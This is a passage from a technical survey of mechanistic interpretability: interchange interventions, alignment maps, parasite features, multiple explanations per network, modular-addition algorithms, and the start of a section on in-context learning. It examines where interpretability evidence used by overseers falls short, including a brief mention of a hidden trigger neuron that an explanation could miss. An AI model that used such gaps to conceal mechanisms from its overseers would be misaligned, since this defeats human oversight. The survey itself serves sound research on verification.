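y = ReLU(ReLU(d₁ − d₂) + ReLU(d₂ − d₁) − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂).

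An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". If only one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, the sum inside the outer ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0.

The translation reads B₁ as 1 when the first two neurons are equal, and B₂ as 1 when the other two are. To test it, we can use interchange interventions. These are the activation patches of the Louvre example, but the researcher now makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm as well and compares the results. Here the values for B₁ come from one run (the source) and go into another (the base):

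| Run | First layer | d₁, d₂ | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Base with B₁ from source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

In both the network and the circuit, neither input gives a "yes" by itself, but the mixture does. The output depends only on d₁ and d₂, which are always 0 or 1, so checking four cases covers every possible swap, and the equation holds exactly in all four.

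The correspondence between the network and the circuit holds only for values that some input can produce. If someone forced the first two neurons both to 1, they would be equal, so the translation would give "match". But d₁ would be 2, and if the second pair matched, the network would output "no" where the circuit outputs "yes". No input puts this network in that state, but in a larger network it is much harder to know which states inputs can reach.

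### Finding variables in trained networks

Trained networks rarely store each of an algorithm's variables in separate neurons. Suppose two neurons hold u + v and u − v, where u and v are the quantities the algorithm uses. Swapping either neuron's activation changes both quantities. To swap u alone, a researcher has to convert the two activations into u and v, swap u, and convert back. The conversion function is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a network on the pairs task could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂, but found both variables after rotating the space of activations.

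The usual method for finding such a rotation is distributed alignment search. It learns a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix Q, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = (I − QᵀQ)h_base + QᵀQh_source.

Gradient descent adjusts Q to make the network's outputs after a swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tested base-and-source pairs on which the two outputs agree. Guessing would score about 50% in the pairs task, which has two possible answers.

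The search trains the map to raise the same score that researchers report. Researchers compute this score on pairs held out from training, which guards against simple memorising, but a sufficiently flexible map might still compute part of the algorithm itself.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this worry is justified. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

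- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The proof does not require the network's workings to resemble the algorithm's. Roughly speaking, if every input produces a different activation, a map can use the activation to identify the input and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, the map can return some activation that produces the required output. This is the same trick Putnam used, but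 here it works even under the interventions.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some, using reversible neural networks as the maps. On the pairs task, the most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights.

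A model with random weights has learned nothing, so the skill must have come from the map. The maps also fitted, though less well, fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters that never learned the task.

The more the model was trained, the simpler the map could be. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. This suggests that training builds something like the algorithm, in a form that can be recovered with simple maps.

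However, one proposed algorithm for the pairs task scored near 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the alignment. The language-model map also had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training.

### Many explanations of one network

Even without elaborate maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, a circuit can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether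 only the second is 1, then output 1 if either check succeeds.

When Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits first, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found that both fitted, with 159 ways of placing them in the network that gave perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

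As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Every network had more than one explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

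The problem does not seem to go away in larger networks, although some of it might be an artefact of tiny networks doing simple tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found it in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained language models. It found that alternatives were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. In one of its studies, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

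Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't always settle which algorithm a network runs, because two explanations can be equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone. But if A is set to 0 while the input is 1, the output stays at 1 because B still works, whereas an explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. In this example, intervening on single nodes shows that the correct explanation includes both. An overseer who accepted the explanation with A alone might disable A and wrongly expect the behaviour to stop.

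Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that a network has several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. If an overseer only wants to predict or control a network in the cases researchers tested, any explanation that works in those cases is enough. The choice of explanation matters when they make different predictions about other inputs or untried edits.

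### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but cannot bend it. Many researchers already do this and have found linear directions for a wide range of variables in language models. The Pythia results are also encouraging, because the linear maps' accuracy roughly tracked the model's performance as it learned.

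Linear maps will miss variables that a network stores in some other way. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Failing to find a variable with a linear search is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't store it.

Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then adds a hypothetical neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Suppose also that another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are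 singular, so both have a value of −1 in that direction.

The subjects differ by 6 in gender and by 0 in number, so swapping the activation along the line halfway between these two directions adds 3 to both coordinates. "The man" moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb becomes "are". The verb changes because the swap carries gender information from a neuron that does nothing into the direction that the model uses for number. This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The result is called a parasite feature.

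They then found parasite features in real models, using maps that add a two-dimensional linear stretch to the usual rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry the 1 in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. They could not find such a variable with rotations alone, but with the slightly more flexible maps they found one that did well on this test.

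If the model used that variable to carry, deleting it should spoil the model's arithmetic, but accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional parts of the same layer left accuracy at about 99.1%. This test isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for deleted parts. But the researchers could also use the direction that separates carrying from not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. They allow that the model may still represent a carry somewhere, perhaps non-linearly. They also proved, under stricter assumptions, that rotations alone can produce parasite features.

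Another reply is to permit complex maps but penalise them, though nobody knows how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers did not resolve the same argument about probes, where a powerful classifier can learn a variable that the model itself never uses.

Comparing scores is more useful here than applying a fixed penalty. A high score is evidence that the network runs an algorithm only to the extent that the score would have been lower if it did not. The eight-layer map fails this test because it scores almost perfectly on a random model. The linear map does much better on this test. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a sensible minimum check, but it might still miss a parasite feature because trained models contain many well-organised directions that a map could connect.

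### Predicting what comes next

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible translation, as long as the interventions match, but they deny that every such fact explains much. In one of their examples, a circuit computes the final answer to the pairs task in one step, without comparing the second pair separately. Its variable D₁ represents whether the first pair matches, and D₂ represents the final answer. Comparing D₁ with D₂ recovers whether the second pair matches, so the one-step circuit translates perfectly into the three-gate one. But changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone requires rewriting the rule that computes D₂, which is a much stranger operation than changing a value.

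On one view, the reluctance to say that this circuit "really" runs the three-gate algorithm comes from wanting a good explanation, which should predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing comparisons should also manage shapes and arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm attributed to a network should likewise predict new behaviour. The map in the Pythia experiment doesn't meet this standard, because it failed on new names.

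This standard seems right for safety, since an overseer who cared only about cases already tested could look up the results. The difficulty is then in choosing the new cases, because a translation that predicts well on the chosen ones may fail on others.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of their five tasks asked whether a price lay between two bounds. They used distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables on ordinary prompts, then changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, and they aimed to predict which answers would be wrong.

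Their best method takes the located variable from a new prompt and copies it into several old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from its activations. The score is again AUC, here for rating correct answers above wrong ones. On the price task with dollars, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 and the copying method scored 0.907. With lira, the probe dropped to 0.627, while copying scored 0.856.

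Copying performed best in eight of the ten changed settings. It performed less well where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, none of the methods based on located variables predicted better than the model's confidence. Higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally went with better prediction, but not once it was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had high accuracy but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

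This is the best evidence here that an overseer can learn something about untested inputs by locating an algorithm. However, it covers only averages on changes the researchers chose, and even a score of 0.856 means about one pair in seven is ranked the wrong way round.

### From an algorithm to a safety claim

A good implementation result supports the claim that an algorithm is present in a network, but a high accuracy score alone is not enough. The map between the network and the algorithm should be simple, work on new inputs, and fail on an untrained copy of the network. Deleting a variable should also damage the behaviour that supposedly depends on it, unless the network has a backup. The carry variable in Llama passed the swapping test but failed this deletion test.

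An average-case claim rests on a score averaged over swaps, but an overseer usually cares about ordinary runs. At 95%, one swap in twenty gives a result the algorithm doesn't predict, and these failures may all involve the same kind of input. Confirming that a score clears a threshold can also take many experiments. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that the number needed grew with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 100 times as many experiments as a gap of 0.1.

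Worst-case claims require the equation to hold for every input. We could check this for the pairs network because it has only 16 inputs and four cases. For language models, researchers test only a sample of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. It defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, so a model can meet the definition regardless of what it does on inputs outside that dataset.

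Showing that a network implements an algorithm does not establish that it contains no other mechanism. Constructive abstraction allows some of the network's variables to correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and a trigger like neuron T in the near/far network could be one of them. The XOR results also show that finding one algorithm in a network doesn't rule out another.

For claims about interventions, a successful swap is direct evidence of that swap's effect on the inputs tested, even for a parasite feature, but it does not show what other edits will do. For example, deleting Llama's supposed carry variable to stop the model from carrying would have changed almost nothing.

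A circuit found in one network may not exist in another, even if the two behave identically, so a claim that it persists needs new evidence for each network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

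The choice of analysis also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that a circuit filed by a developer as evidence does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. The alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism. An overseer who receives one circuit should ask how many other analyses the developer ran and whether they gave the same result.

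## Modular addition: one task, several algorithmic descriptions

Before researchers can test which algorithm a network runs, they have to decide whether two descriptions refer to different algorithms or to the same one in different words. Two children who add by carrying the 1 use the same method even if only one of them writes the 1 down. A child who counts on fingers uses a different method but gets the same answers. The most closely studied case in neural networks is modular addition. Since 2023, researchers have described small networks trained on this task in at least half a dozen ways, and they still disagree about which descriptions refer to different algorithms.

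Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. The networks take a and b as input and produce a logit for each possible answer c, from 0 to p − 1. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the networks on all of them.

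### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The procedure they found places each number on a circle. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, and does the same for b. It then finds the angle for a + b with two standard identities:

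cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn of the circle leads back to the same point, so the remainder takes care of itself. The logit for each answer c is

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is correct.

Take p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, so that w is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point for 2, at 144°. The logit for 2 is therefore 1. The logits for 1 and 3, each 72° away, are 0.31, and those for 0 and 4, each 144° away, are −0.81.

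One frequency is not enough when p is large. For p = 113, the closest wrong answers would get a logit of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. A weighted sum of these waves explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the network's error rose significantly. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

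### The pizza

The clock method has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). An attention layer can do this because its shares depend on the input and it then multiplies activations by them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what happens as attention loses that ability. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 its attention is constant. (Some later papers reverse the scale.)

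With constant attention, a network can add the two points but cannot multiply their coordinates. The midpoint between 3 and 4 in the example is (−0.25, −0.77), at an angle of 252° and 0.81 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, the angle of 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add to 2, and their midpoint is at 72°, which also doubles to 144°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm and Nanda and colleagues' method the clock.

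Neurons can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock formula times the midpoint's distance from the centre. Here are three pairs that all sum to 2 when p = 5 and k = 1:

| Inputs | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 | Pizza lead over the next-best answer |
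|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The extra factor shrinks all the logits for a pair by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one is largest unless it is zero. When p is odd, the factor is never zero, and the two exact formulas give the same answer for every input. When p is even, the factor is zero if a and b are directly opposite each other, and the formulas differ. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza formula gives every answer a logit of zero for both pairs, while the clock formula still gives the right answers.

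Trained networks follow these formulas only approximately, so even for odd p the methods can give different answers when a and b are nearly opposite. With p = 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, the factor falls as low as 0.027, and a small error can then change the answer. They saw this when they deleted all but one circle from a network with constant attention, and its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, the same network reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention still scored 100% with three circles.

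To sort networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined distance irrelevance as the average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means a − b largely determines the logit, as in the pizza formula. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. As the attention rate rose, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention rates.

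Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### Inside the neuron layer

Both accounts describe what enters and leaves the layer of neurons, but not how its several hundred ReLUs turn one into the other. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier researchers had in effect checked this layer by running it on every input. The paper instead examines the layer's internal workings in a network with constant attention and p = 59.

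Nearly every neuron responded mainly to a single frequency. Apart from the pizza factor, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency, the input to a neuron was close to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where the phase φ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. The neuron's weight to answer c was close to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase was double the input phase. The phases were also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then much like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, which is how people estimate an integral numerically. The integral is

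∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Multiplied by the pizza factor, this gives the pizza logit. The neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. (Yip and colleagues also measured understanding by how little computation it takes to prove a bound on that error.)

They then trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. The 100 matching networks had 358 network-frequency pairs, and the sum was within 10% of the integral in 295 of them. The phases were roughly evenly spread in only 54 of the 100. Numerical integration is therefore a good description of most, but not all, networks trained this way.

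Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted their supposed pizza network's logits better than the pizza formula did. The R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.98 for the clock and 0.86 for the pizza. The clock fits better because each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the correct answer's logit when the pizza factor is close to zero. If the term had half the weight of the main one, for example, the correct logit would vary only between 0.5 and 0.75, instead of between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same effect, but they thought these played no significant role in the final predictions.

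He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still thought that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. They found the same doubled phases in networks with p = 23, and describe the neurons as holding a majority vote in which each neuron is noisy but evenly spread phases cancel the noise. Their theory uses neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The sum over neurons of one frequency is then proportional to

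2cos(w(a + b − c)) + cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c)).

If the network uses all the frequencies equally, the highest peak is at the right answer, with two lower peaks at 2a and 2b. A trigonometric identity shows that this expression is also proportional to the pizza formula with its extra factor squared. The majority vote and the pizza are therefore closely related descriptions, though they emphasize different things.

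### Representations, cosets and remainders

Researchers also asked whether the clock is a special case of something broader. The numbers modulo p form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 ways to reorder five items form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn group operations through representations. A representation assigns each element x a matrix ρ(x), so that ρ(x)ρ(y) is the matrix for x combined with y. The logit for c is the trace (the sum of diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation of the plane by the angle wa. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, so the logit is 2cos(w(a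 + b − c)), twice the clock formula.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings and found circuits built on cosets instead. One coset contains all the reorderings that move item 1 to place 3. If one reordering moves item 1 to place 5 and the next moves whatever is in place 5 to place 3, the combination belongs to that coset. Enough facts of this kind determine the whole reordering. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who favour the coset account, write in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Stander and colleagues trained networks under the same conditions as the earlier work and refuted its claim to be universal.

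The disagreement is hard to settle by looking for traces of representations in the activations. A network that tracks cosets will also appear to use representations, because the coset information it tracks, such as whether a reordering moves item 1 to place 3, is also an entry in a matrix representation. A better test would look at which quantities the network combines.

McCracken and colleagues extended the coset idea to modular addition using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number is in both the list 3, 10, 17, … and the list 10, 23, 36, …, so it must be 10. Each list is a coset. A prime modulus p can't be factored in this way, but a neuron can still group numbers approximately. When p = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has exactly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. When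 p = 67, its value falls from 1 at 0 to 0.98 at 12 and 0.59 at 60. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers for which a neuron has similar values an approximate coset. One frequency only narrows down the answer, but several together identify it.

How many frequencies does this take? Suppose the logits are a plain sum of m cosine waves with random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

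m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead greater than 0.1m when p is 113, and 13 are enough when p is a million. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with values of p spanning several orders of magnitude, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, as their theory predicts.

At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure, because the description leaves out how the network combines a and b, which is where they differ. The description also corrects an earlier claim by Nanda and colleagues, who modelled most neurons with products of sines and cosines. McCracken and colleagues found that a wave in a plus a wave in b better fits the input to the first layer of neurons.

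### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

In December 2025, some of the same researchers went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention run the same algorithm. Suppose that each neuron's input has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

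If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the group of neurons depends on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, and they fill a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons can keep all four coordinates of a and b, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and found the disc in both. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons' phases had almost the same distribution for the two kinds of attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

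This is strong evidence that both kinds of network pass much the same information to the neuron layer, but weaker evidence that they do the same thing with it. The same paper also compared them by gradient symmetricity, another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which checks whether slightly changing the representation of a affects a logit in the same way as slightly changing that of b. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of network were 0.78 apart on this measure and only 0.03 apart in where their neurons respond most strongly. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded to a product term that the simple formula leaves out.

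Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks that had no attention on p = 31 and measured a distance irrelevance above 0.97, well inside the clock's range. Their networks receive a and b separately, as did the networks in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. Clocks clearly occur if "clock" refers to the pattern of the logits. But if it means that the angle of a + b is already present before the neuron layer, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may be right that clocks don't occur.

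Causal abstraction makes the disagreement precise. Suppose that, with p = 5, researchers copy the network's state just before the neuron layer from a run on 1 and 1 into a run on 0 and 2. Under the clock account, both runs hold the angle for 2 at that point, so the swap should change nothing. Under the pizza account, the logit for 2 should rise from 0.31 to 1. All networks that add correctly count as running the same algorithm if researchers compare only the final answers, but hardly any two do if they compare every neuron. Anyone who claims that two networks run the same algorithm therefore needs to list which quantities match.

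The papers compare different quantities, so several of them could be right. Yip and colleagues' integral was ordinary progress because it filled a gap without overturning the pizza account of the main frequencies. Their result on secondary frequencies and the discovery of the pizza disc inside a network labelled a clock were corrections. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem mostly describes the computation at a different level.

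### What the descriptions let researchers predict

Nanda and colleagues used their description to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones until it suddenly improves much later. In their main network, the improvement came after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. At earlier stages of training, they deleted the final network's five frequencies from the logits and measured how much the training error rose. This effect grew steadily from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 while accuracy on new pairs hardly moved, so the clock circuit was forming long before the sudden improvement.

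An overseer would want a warning like this before a dangerous ability appears. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They also describe a 2023 theory by Varma and colleagues that did make new predictions. It treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. It correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. This prediction does not depend on the Fourier details.

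He and colleagues' theory allows some predictions about a network before training starts. In their theory, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how strong each one is in the random starting weights and how well its input and output phases line up. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) study why circles form. They calculate that a circle does better than a more spread-out arrangement once weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) passes a threshold, which falls as the number of possible answers grows. Their theory assumes a single circle, but most of the networks described above use several.

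*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the trigonometric identities in a different kind of network, image generators trained to take pictures of two numbers and draw a picture of their sum. Their attention layer contained the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contained the products that the identities require.

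An overseer who knows which algorithm a network uses may still be unable to predict how it will respond to an edit or to further training. Sager and colleagues trained networks from the same starting weights and data, varying only how strongly the learning signal reached each neuron. By the paper's tests, all the networks that learned to generalise used the same Fourier method. But the outgoing weights of the first hidden layer were concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons under ordinary training, and spread over about 254 when every neuron got an equally strong signal. The more concentrated networks performed worse when random neurons were removed, but learned subtraction about twice as fast.

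### Passing the tests with a layer unexplained

Nanda and colleagues' account passed demanding tests in 2023. In one, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and the network's error rose by only 3%. Nobody explained how the ReLUs produced the right waves until Yip and colleagues found the integral a year later. The tests could not reveal this gap, because replacing a neuron with a formula for its output shows only that the formula fits, not how the weights produce that output.

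Tests based on performance can also miss parts of the computation. Sager and colleagues fitted the clock formula to their networks' logits, and the formula alone gave the right answer for every pair held out of training. But it explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of the normally trained networks. The other 43% varied so much between training runs that it probably isn't a second shared algorithm, and nobody has described what it does. Similarly, error fell when Nanda and colleagues removed everything but five frequencies, which shows that the rest was unnecessary for good performance, but not that it was absent or had no effect.

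Anyone can run the addition networks on every pair and check the answers, so none of this makes them unsafe. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so an unexplained layer there is a serious gap. Yip and colleagues say that such a gap leaves room for inputs that disturb the model in unforeseen ways, and makes it harder to detect anomalies or guarantee worst-case behaviour. An overseer would therefore be sensible to ask, for each layer, whether researchers derived its output from its weights or only matched a formula to that output.

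Searching for a known algorithm can also fail when the algorithm is there. In 2024, researchers reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, rather than the few clear ones seen in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a clock in such a network after relabelling the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which revealed a circle that is invisible in the usual order. For example, with p = 5, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the discrete logarithm of 3 is 3 and that of 4 is 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 then becomes adding 3 and 2 modulo 4, which gives 1. The answer is therefore 2¹ = 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

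## In-context learning described as gradient descent or Bayesian updating

Each addition network learned one task in training. A language model can also pick up a new task from its prompt. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", the model will probably continue with "pain", although no instruction mentions French. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

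Researchers have matched in-context learning to two well-known procedures. One is gradient descent, the step-by-step method that developers use to train networks. The other is Bayesian updating, here applied to the possible rules behind the examples. Either way, the researchers claim an equivalence, meaning that the model answers as the procedure would if it were given the same examples. Such a claim can mean three different things:

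- Some setting of a transformer's weights would run the procedure.
- A small transformer, trained on problems that suit the procedure, does run it.
- A language model trained on ordinary text does run it.

Only the last of these matters directly to someone overseeing a language model. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) objects that the best-known results concern specially built or trained transformers, and that calling both these and pretrained language models "transformers" obscures the difference.

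### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output at 3. Gradient descent can fit a rule of the form y = wx, starting from w = 0. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, measure the error on n examples by

R(w) = (1/2n) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

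At w = 0, the slope of this error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. One step of size 0.4 moves w to 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

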